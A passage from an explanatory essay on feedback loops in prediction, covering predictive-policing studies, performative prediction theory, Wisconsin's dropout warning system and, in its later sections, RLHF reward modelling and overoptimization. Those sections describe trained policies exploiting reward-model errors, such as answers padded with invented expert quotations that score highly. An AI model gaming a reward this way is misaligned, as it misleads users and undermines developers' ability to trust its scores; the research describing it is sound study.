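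The researchers also tested the urn with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, gradually discarding old records. When only discovered incidents counted, an area with 56.7% of the crime in a pair of areas ended up with all the patrols. With the filter, its share of patrols settled close to its share of crime. They then replaced the urn with the algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. Its results varied widely from run to run without the filter, but fluctuated around the correct share once the filter was added.

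### Oakland on paper and Los Angeles on the street

The Oakland data came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who had earlier applied PredPol's algorithm to the city's drug-crime records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income parts of the city as elsewhere, while estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This result involved no feedback, because the algorithm was reproducing the pattern in its starting data.

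Lum and Isaac simulated feedback by increasing recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and adding the extra crimes to its data. The forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm would respond if patrols uncovered more crime, but does not measure how much more they actually uncover.

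In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it left drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum answered that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, and that reports from the public may also be biased.

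*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzes arrests from a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas, called boxes. The map came from either an algorithm or the division's own crime analysts, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

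The ethnic makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. The number of arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm, but its boxes also had far more reported crime:

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm |
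|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Police can arrest many more people from one group in the places they target even when the ethnic makeup of arrests is similar. In Southwest's boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, although they fell slightly across the whole division. The researchers note that they can't tell whether the arrests were already biased, only whether the algorithm changed the pattern. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* adds that several researchers who wrote the trial's original 2015 paper had a financial stake in PredPol.

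The trial doesn't refute the urn model or the Oakland simulation, because it tested a system with much weaker feedback. Residents can report a burglary whether or not police patrol their street. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that develops slowly. The two kinds of map alternated at random in the same divisions, so if patrols had gradually distorted the crime records, the distortion could have affected both kinds. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for a system that uses arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

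Data on reported crime is also selective, because victims don't report every crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crime in Bogotá. In the simulation, districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime rates warranted, even without any feedback from patrols.

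Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They found feedback loops with both PredPol's algorithm and conventional hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest. PredPol's patrols were fairer on average, but the researchers concluded that its bias grew faster, so it might have become the less fair method in a longer simulation. In some settings, the loop sent a growing share of officers to white neighborhoods.

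## Performative prediction: when a deployed model changes the population

Patrols may deter crime, in which case a crime forecast that directs them changes the outcome it was meant to predict. The urn model of policing leaves out this effect by assuming that crime rates stay the same wherever officers go.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem makes economic forecasting impossible, because people act on any forecast they trust and so change the result. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the 1954 argument in a 2025 survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Suppose someone publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and a small change in the forecast changes the result only a little. A forecast of 0% can't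 be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so some forecast from 0% to 100% must equal the result it causes.

The argument fails if the reaction can change abruptly as the prediction changes. Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted chance of dropping out is at least 50%, and students always graduate with help and always drop out without it. No prediction can come true. If the school keeps retraining its model on the results, the predictions will alternate between 0% and 100% forever, as in an abstract example in *Performative Prediction*, the 2020 paper that brought the problem into machine learning.

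### The distribution map

Perdomo and his co-authors describe people's reactions to a model with a *distribution map*, D(θ). θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, and D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with them. For a lender, D(θ) covers both who applies and how often they repay, but it doesn't separate the model's effects on each or explain them. The distribution depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution. Later versions of the theory drop this restriction, which would matter if, for example, borrowers took years to recover from a default.

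A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

The model with the lowest performative risk is *performatively optimal*. A model is *performatively stable* if, once it is deployed, no other model has a lower average loss on the resulting data. A lender can check for stability by deploying a model, collecting the outcomes and fitting a new model to them. If the new model is no better on these data, the old one is stable. The lender can't check for optimality this way, because it has no data on how people would have reacted to models it never used.

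*Repeated retraining* starts from some model θ₀ and always chooses the next model as the best fit to the latest data:

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t).

A stable model is therefore one that retraining leaves unchanged. This assumes the lender learns everyone's outcome after each deployment. If it learns only the outcomes of accepted applicants, retraining can end far from the stable model, as the example from Valdrighi and colleagues showed.

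### When retraining settles down

Suppose that a model makes a single prediction, θ, and that outcomes then average 10 + εθ. The number ε measures how strongly people react. If the model minimizes squared error, each round of retraining sets the prediction to the average outcome of the previous round, so θ_{t+1} = 10 + εθ_t. Starting from a prediction of 0, this gives:

| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = −0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
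|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 53.7 |
| Long run | 20 | 6.7 | no limit |

With ε = 0.5, a higher prediction raises outcomes, but each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to 20. At 20, the average outcome is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining no longer changes the prediction. With ε = −0.5, a higher prediction lowers outcomes, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam there. The predictions then alternate above and below the stable value, getting closer to it each round. With ε = 1.2, each increase in the prediction raises outcomes by even more, so the retrained prediction is always too low.

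The main theorem of *Performative Prediction* extends this to models with many parameters. It uses three constants:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data react. If the parameters move by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε. The theorem measures this by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one has to shift the cases in one distribution to turn it into the other.
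- The *smoothness* β limits how much the data affect the fit. If a case moves by one unit, the slope of its loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the parameters move by one unit, the slope changes by at least γ. A large γ means that the loss has a sharp low point, which a small change in the data can't shift far.

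If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds, the model's distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)^k times its starting distance. For the loss ½(z − θ)², the slope is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1 and the condition is that ε is below 1. With ε = 0.5, the distance to the stable prediction falls from 20 to about 0.02 in ten rounds.

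This works because each round of retraining brings any two deployed models closer together when εβ/γ is below 1. If their parameters are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd. After each model is retrained on its own data, the average slope on the first dataset is zero at the first retrained model, because that is the lowest point. The slope on the second dataset at the same place can be at most βεd. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the lowest point on the second dataset, which is the second retrained model, is at most βεd/γ away. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1 and one of the models is the stable model, which retraining doesn't move, the other must approach it. In the router experiment described earlier, the multiplier was at most about 0.07 near the stable model.

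All three conditions are necessary. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature and γ is zero. If the current model is θ = 1, the outcome is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Retraining to θ = −1 makes the outcome negative, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

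The theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, *Performative Prediction* proves only that retraining gets close to the stable model, and only if ε is less than half the earlier limit.

Large neural networks, including reward models, generally don't have a strongly convex loss, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an alternative from Mofakhami and colleagues that doesn't require the loss to be convex in the parameters. It instead places a stronger condition on people's reactions, which is that two models with similar predictions must produce similar data, even if their parameters are far apart.

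Economists who study deliberate gaming often assume that all applicants respond in the same, perfectly rational way. Under this assumption, a slight change in a lender's threshold can make the whole population's behavior jump. The survey reports that a stable model may also no longer exist once some applicants don't respond at all. Adding random variation to the assumed responses makes the conclusions less fragile.

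### A stable model can be a poor one

The stable model was also optimal in the example of a single prediction, but *Performative Prediction* gives an example in which the two differ. Each case has a feature x that is either 1 or −1. The model's predicted probability of a "yes" is ½ + θx, while the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

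Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and consider the cases with x = 1. The stable model has θ = 0.25, so it predicts "yes" with probability 75%, and 75% of these cases turn out "yes". The optimal model has θ = 0.33 and predicts 83%, but only 77% turn out "yes". Its squared error is still lower, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make outcomes more certain and therefore easier to predict.

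Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing the loss *learning*, which means fitting the present data better, and *steering*, which means moving the data somewhere that makes prediction easier. On the data that the stable model produces, switching to the optimal model would raise the squared error by 0.007. The resulting change in the data would then lower it by 0.011, so the error would fall overall.

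"Optimal" here means best for whoever wants a low prediction loss. If "yes" means repaying a loan, people with x = −1 repay 25% of the time under the stable model but only 23% under the optimal one. The lender predicts better under the optimal model partly because more of these borrowers default.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, criticize the theory's early focus on stable models. They compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears nothing that contradicts them. In one of their examples, retraining converges to the worst model available. One can think of the model as a shop's decision about how heavily to promote a product, represented by θ between 0 and 1. Promotion costs θ²/2 and revenue is θz, where z is customers' interest, so the shop's loss is θ²/2 − θz. Customers' interest rises with promotion, according to z = 0.75θ.

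A shop that takes current interest as given does best by setting θ equal to z. If it starts with full promotion, it finds that interest is 0.75 and reduces promotion to 0.75. Interest then falls to 0.56, and the shop cuts promotion again. Here β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, so the theorem applies and retraining converges to the single stable model, θ = 0. But the shop's profit falls at every step, from 0.25 under full promotion, which is the most it can earn, to 0.14, then 0.08, and eventually nothing.

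The original paper does guarantee that stable and optimal models are within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. In the shop's case L is 1, so the bound is 1.5. Since θ only ranges from 0 to 1, any two models are within 1 of each other anyway, and the bound rules nothing out. Miller and colleagues show that the bound is also uninformative in their example whenever ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, where retraining converges but leads to the worst outcome.

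Their remedy is to estimate the reaction first. The institution deploys randomly chosen models, measures how the data move, and then computes which model would do best after that movement. They tested this on simulated data in which outcomes shifted in proportion to the model's parameters. When the reaction was very weak (ε = 0.01), ordinary retraining methods came close to the optimum. When it was very strong (ε = 100), those methods made no progress, while the two-stage method soon found a good model. However, the simulated reactions had exactly the form that the method assumes, and few lenders or schools could deploy random models on real people.

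Perfect accuracy would not be enough to decide which model to use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however people react to the predictions, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a school that wants its students to graduate should hope that its predictions of dropping out turn out wrong.

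### Early warnings in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin's education department ran such a system, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. Each year it estimated how likely middle-school students were to graduate from high school on time, from more than 40 features, such as test scores and family income. It labeled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk, and recommended that schools attend to the high-risk group first. If the system worked, a high-risk label would make a student more likely to graduate.

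*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 students who had received predictions in eighth grade. The predictions ranked students well. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. But these differences can't show whether the labels helped, because the high-risk students were less likely to graduate even before they were labeled.

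The researchers separated the two with a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. The system added a margin of error, about 0.03 for most students, to each student's estimated chance of graduating, and labeled the student high risk if the result was below 0.785. A student with an estimate of 0.754 was therefore high risk, and one with 0.756 was moderate risk, although the two were otherwise much alike. If the label made no difference, graduation rates should change smoothly across the cutoff.

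The researchers estimated that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The data are compatible with a worthwhile benefit and with none. Looking only at schools that actively used the system didn't resolve this uncertainty. The estimate also applies only to students near the cutoff, and it compares two labels within the system, so it can't show how the same students would have done without the system.

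The system's estimates were also too low. White students whose estimated chance of graduating was around 35% did so about 80% of the time. Successful help for high-risk students would raise their graduation rate above the estimates, but the gap is far larger than any effect of the label that the researchers found, so most of it probably comes from the model itself.

The effect may have been weak because schools lacked the guidance or money to act on the labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never prescribed what schools should do with the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did.

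Any feedback into the model would also have been slow. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because the state had to wait for them to finish high school. Annual retraining therefore still used labels from many years earlier.

Perdomo and colleagues doubt that Wisconsin needed individual predictions. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, a student's own features added little to the forecast. They argue that directing help by school and district would have raised graduation rates at least as much as targeting individual students, but they warn against applying this conclusion to places that are less segregated or otherwise different.

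### Performative power in online search

Online platforms can act on their predictions immediately. A search engine that expects users to like a page puts it near the top, where more people click on it. Hardt and colleagues introduced *performative power* to measure how much a firm can influence its users in this way. The measure compares what each user does now with what they would do if the firm changed its algorithm, such as by swapping two results, and averages the difference over all users. The firm's performative power is the largest average difference it could produce with any change available to it, so an experiment that tests a single change gives a lower bound on that power.

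In 2024 Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with a browser extension that changed the position of search results. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report, consistently ranking the first result lower changed the traffic to it by as much as 66%. To relate this to a firm's influence over a whole market, they consider a website competing with one of Google's own services. They suppose that 80% of its search visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those come while the site is among the top two results. They also assume that the effect is a fifth smaller in second place and, to be cautious, use the smaller effect for both places. Google could then influence

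0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic. Only the 66% comes from the experiment. The 80% is close to a figure from the European Commission's case against Google over its shopping service, and the rest are assumptions.

This is much stronger evidence of an effect than the Wisconsin study provides, but the outcomes are very different. A click happens within seconds, and the ranking determines what the user sees, whereas graduation comes four years after the prediction and depends on whether a school acts on it. The search experiment also doesn't show that users' tastes changed, since they may simply have clicked on whatever was at the top.

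Performative power also limits what a firm can gain by steering. Under suitable conditions on the loss, a model that fits present data as well as possible is worse than the optimal model by at most a constant times the firm's performative power, so a firm with no such power can do no better than fit present data. In a simplified market, a monopolist has the most power, while two firms that offer interchangeable services have none, because users can freely leave either one.

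### Changing the world and learning from it

Both kinds of evidence concern people who had already received a prediction or a ranking. An institution may instead try a model on a sample and then want to know how well it will work for everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask what the institution can learn from the sample if people in it, the wider population or both react to the predictions.

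A model's *excess risk* is the amount by which its loss on the population exceeds the lowest possible loss. In ordinary learning theory, excess risk has an upper limit that shrinks towards zero as the sample size n grows. Rodemann and colleagues prove a limit for the case where at most m of the n people in the sample change in response to the model in any round. Their limit has an extra term that rises with m/n, so collecting a larger sample doesn't remove the term if m/n stays the same. The limit can also grow with each round of retraining on the sample. It grows exponentially if people's reactions and the model's responses to them are strong enough to reinforce each other, but levels off if they are weak.

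In the worst case, the sample and the population react to the model in opposite ways. The researchers give the example of a navigation app that a company tests on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The test drivers might trust the app and make its predictions come true, while the other drivers react against it and make them false. The predictions would then be very accurate in the test but fail after the release.

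For this situation, Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the initial model, before any retraining, because it has the strongest guarantee. The later data are still useful for estimating how many people will react. This recommendation is consistent with the theorem on repeated retraining, which covers the case where each new model learns from the reactions of the whole population. Here, each new model learns from the changed behavior of one sample, before the population has reacted to anything.

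The researchers illustrate their results with German employment records. Job centers may use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and effective training then makes the predictions wrong. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one feature within 14 days. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.30 nats. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this and people's reactions to predictions for 0.29, although only 3% of the people had a changed feature. A model that always predicts a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 nats, so the guarantee is weak. The records don't include past predictions, so the calculation treats all 1,816 changes as if a model had caused them.

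In a second illustration, Rodemann and colleagues simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, chosen by predicted risk, and assumed that it always led to a job. The more people received training, the weaker the guarantee became. They prove a trade-off between changing the world and having a guarantee, though they describe it as one between changing the world and learning from it. A higher upper limit on error doesn't mean that larger errors occur, and a job center that knew how its training worked could predict the results much more accurately than the limit guarantees.

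## Preference labels on a model's own outputs

RLHF has its own version of selective labels, because raters judge only responses that a model has generated. This table sets out the parallel with lending:

| Lending | RLHF |
|---|---|
| An applicant | A prompt together with one possible response |
| The lender accepts the applicant | The policy generates the response and a rater sees it |
| Whether the borrower repays | Which of two responses the rater chooses |
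| Rejected applicants | Responses that the policy never generated |

Liu, Shi and Sun similarly explain the setup to statisticians by treating the prompt as a recorded feature and the response as a random draw given that prompt.

The parallel with lending is loose in places. A repayment concerns one borrower, whereas a rater's choice compares two responses, so it shows which is better but not whether either is good. Rejected applicants are also real people with a definite default rate, which the lender would like to know. Responses that nobody generated are only possibilities, and most are gibberish, so the developer mainly needs accurate scores for the responses that the policy will produce after training, which depend partly on the scores themselves.

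RLHF labels have one advantage over a court's. A judge may jail a defendant because of something that isn't in the file, but a policy generates each response with a probability that depends only on the prompt, and the reward model receives the same text that the rater reads. The labels are therefore missing at random, as long as nobody filters the comparisons by how raters answered. (Feedback that users volunteer is different, because users decide what to rate.)

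Overlap is the weak point because a language model typically gives every response some probability above zero, but a response with a probability of one in a trillion gets no labels in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result the alignment analogue of *covariate shift*, in which a model is used on different kinds of cases from those in its training data.

### Where RLHF differs from lending

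A developer who samples responses from its own model can calculate the probability of each one, while a lender usually has to estimate how likely it was to accept each applicant. The developer can use these probabilities to reweight old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that its reweighting method needs this probability for every labeled response, so data from other models can be a problem.

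The developer can also request a label for any response, even one that the policy would almost never produce. This usually takes only some of a rater's time, whereas a lender has to risk its money to get a label, and a default may ruin the borrower. But there are far too many possible responses to label, so the developer has to guess which ones will matter.

Policy training makes the problem worse than it is in lending. A lender that overrates a group at least sees the defaults. Policy training makes high-scoring responses more common, even when those scores are too high. If the reward model stays fixed, raters don't see these responses, and the scores go uncorrected unless developers collect new labels in a later round.

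### A response too rare to label

Suppose that one in a million of the starting policy's responses is of a particular type, such as an answer padded with invented quotations from experts. A developer collects 100,000 comparisons, which contain 200,000 responses. The chance that none of them is of this type is

(1 − 0.000001)^200,000 ≈ 82%.

The reward model will still score such a response, but it has to extrapolate from other responses. If raters liked answers with genuine quotations, the score could be high.

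Training can then make the type common. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective given earlier, a response's odds grow by a factor of e^(advantage/β). With β = 0.1, a type that scores one point above all other responses grows from one in a million to about 2% of the policy's output. With an advantage of 1.5 points, the type makes up 77% of the output.

The KL penalty doesn't rule this out. Raising the type's share from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, while raising it to 50% adds 6.2 nats. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out more generally that a policy can stay within a fixed KL divergence and still make some responses enormously more likely, which can amplify the reward model's errors exponentially.

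Extrapolation sometimes works well. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, studied reward models that must judge kinds of text for which they have no labels. They prove an upper limit on the error for unlabeled text:

error on unlabeled text ≤ error on labeled text + (K/2) × distance between the two kinds of text.

K is the most the score can change per unit of distance, and the distance is the earth mover's distance used in the theorem on repeated retraining. The limit is therefore useful only if the score changes gradually and the new text resembles the old. The method trains the reward model to represent both kinds of text similarly. It assumes that people's preferences depend on the same concepts in both.

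In one test, a reward model trained on English answers to legal questions picked the preferred answer 60% of the time when the answers were in Korean. The method raised this to 68%, almost matching the 69% of a model trained on labels for the Korean text. Moving from short arguments to whole student essays was much harder. The rank correlation with the essays' true ratings rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on labeled essays. Nobody had chosen these texts for their high scores, whereas policy training favors high-scoring responses and so is more likely to produce ones where extrapolation fails.

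*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why an ordinary test might miss the problem. In its example, a policy chooses among three responses. The worst response receives the highest reward but has a starting probability of 2%. Reward and quality are still positively correlated across the starting policy's outputs, because the reward ranks the other two responses in the right order and they make up 98% of those outputs.

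### The first measurements of overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a policy is pushed further toward high scores from a reward model. The researchers needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

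They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of responses that users would see without retraining the policy. The KL divergence between the new distribution and the original is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

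With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. α represents the early gains, and β, which is not the KL penalty here, represents the losses that later overtake them. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 responses. Keeping the best of 22,000 loses a quarter of the peak gain, and keeping the best of 24 million gives responses no better than the starting policy's.

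Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

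In these experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty's effect was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the proxy exaggerates the improvement, but the average gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may score very long answers highly even when the extra length no longer helps.

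An imperfect proxy does not always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no harm.

One test question also shows a limitation of the gold model. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" with n = 10. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a lower gold score. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge (0.55 to 0.48). The experiments measure how well a policy satisfies the gold model, which can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

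### Newer and larger experiments

Later work has found the same pattern in larger models and with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading a response. It trained a model on medical questions and used a separate medical benchmark as the gold standard. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. With science questions, the gold score fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

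*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek took this problem into account when training a model with 671 billion parameters. For mathematics and coding, it mostly used rewards based on fixed rules, such as whether an answer was correct. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. The paper doesn't give a curve to compare with the 2022 results.

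In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked more closely at the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 experiments had found no simple formula. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

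This peak rose very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A formula based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted the larger proxies significantly worse. The evidence is therefore stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

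They explain the slow growth with a simple model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed reward. A comparison then gives no information about any response outside it. M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, so the policy can at best learn to choose the best of those. The highest of N normal draws grows only as √(2 log N), which leads to the following limit:

gain in reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

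σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. If every response is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. With 100,000 comparisons, moving the policy by more than about 12 nats can't raise the limit any further.

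These experiments confirm that real reward models can extrapolate, since the proxies improved responses even though all the test prompts were new. The experiments also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed sample instead of training a policy, so they tested the gains from more data but not how reinforcement learning would use that data.

### Low error in testing, a bad policy after training

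*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that optimizing a reward model produces a good policy if the model's error on test comparisons is low enough. However, it also proves that for any fixed error above zero, under some data distributions, a reward model can meet that standard and still lead to a bad policy. Similar problems remain when training includes a KL penalty.

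A limit from Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose that all rewards are between 0 and 1, and consider the gap between the policy's average score and its average true reward. They prove that

gap after training ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution).

The *coverage coefficient* C measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the responses in the reward model's data. If the prompts stay the same, C² is the average of (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))² over responses drawn from π_ref, the policy that supplied the data. C is 1 if the policy hasn't changed. If training makes a one-in-a-million type of response more common and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged, C is about 10 when that type reaches 1% of responses and about 500 when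 it reaches 50%.

Suppose that ordinary responses have a true reward of 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly, but it gives the rare type a score of 1 when its true reward is 0. The mean squared error is then one millionth, and its square root is 0.001. If training raises the rare type to half of all responses, the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the true average falls to 0.25. The gap is 0.5, which equals the limit (500 × 0.001).

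A lower error would prevent this. With a mean squared error of one in 100 million, the reward model could overrate the type by at most 0.1. But a developer would struggle to confirm an error that low by testing. Even a separate test set of 100,000 comparisons would have an 82% chance of containing no response of the rare type, in which case the reward model would appear to make no errors.

### Why offline learning needs broader data

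Some methods skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, treating β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as the score of response y. Such methods are *offline* because they use only the responses already in the dataset. RLHF is *online* in the sense that the policy keeps generating new responses during training and the reward model scores them. Both approaches use the same fixed set of human labels.

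Song and colleagues prove that offline methods need broader data. Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. If A and B are equally good, the starting policy is already the best one under the RLHF objective. DPO trains only on comparisons of A with B, and its loss depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss is therefore the same for the starting policy as for one that gives A and B 1% of the time each and C the other 98%.

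The problem remains even if the scores of A and B are individually almost right. Suppose β is 0.1 and both scores are too low by 0.01. The probabilities of A and B are then 45.2% each, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C. The starting policy never gave C, so the new policy's KL divergence from it is infinite, and so is the penalty in the objective that DPO is supposed to optimize. We can't detect this from the dataset because it doesn't contain C.

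In online training, the developer calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own new responses, so the penalty rises if the policy starts to give C. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most 2R/β. Online training therefore needs only *local coverage*, which limits how many times likelier any policy within this divergence can make a response than the starting policy does. Offline methods need *global coverage*, which applies such a limit to every possible policy. If the starting policy gives a response with a probability of one in a million, that limit must be at least a million, because some possible policy always gives that response.

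Local coverage may still be a demanding condition. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 20 nats, and a divergence of only 13.8 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million response certain. New responses can reveal that a policy has drifted, but without new labels they can't reveal that the reward model has overrated the responses the policy drifted toward.

Song and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to DPO. The penalty is computed on new responses and requires no extra labels. In a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and its KL divergence from the starting policy fell from 69 to 49 nats.

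DPO can also overoptimize, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that judged performance rises and then falls than that it follows the 2022 formula.

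## Repeated rounds of RLHF

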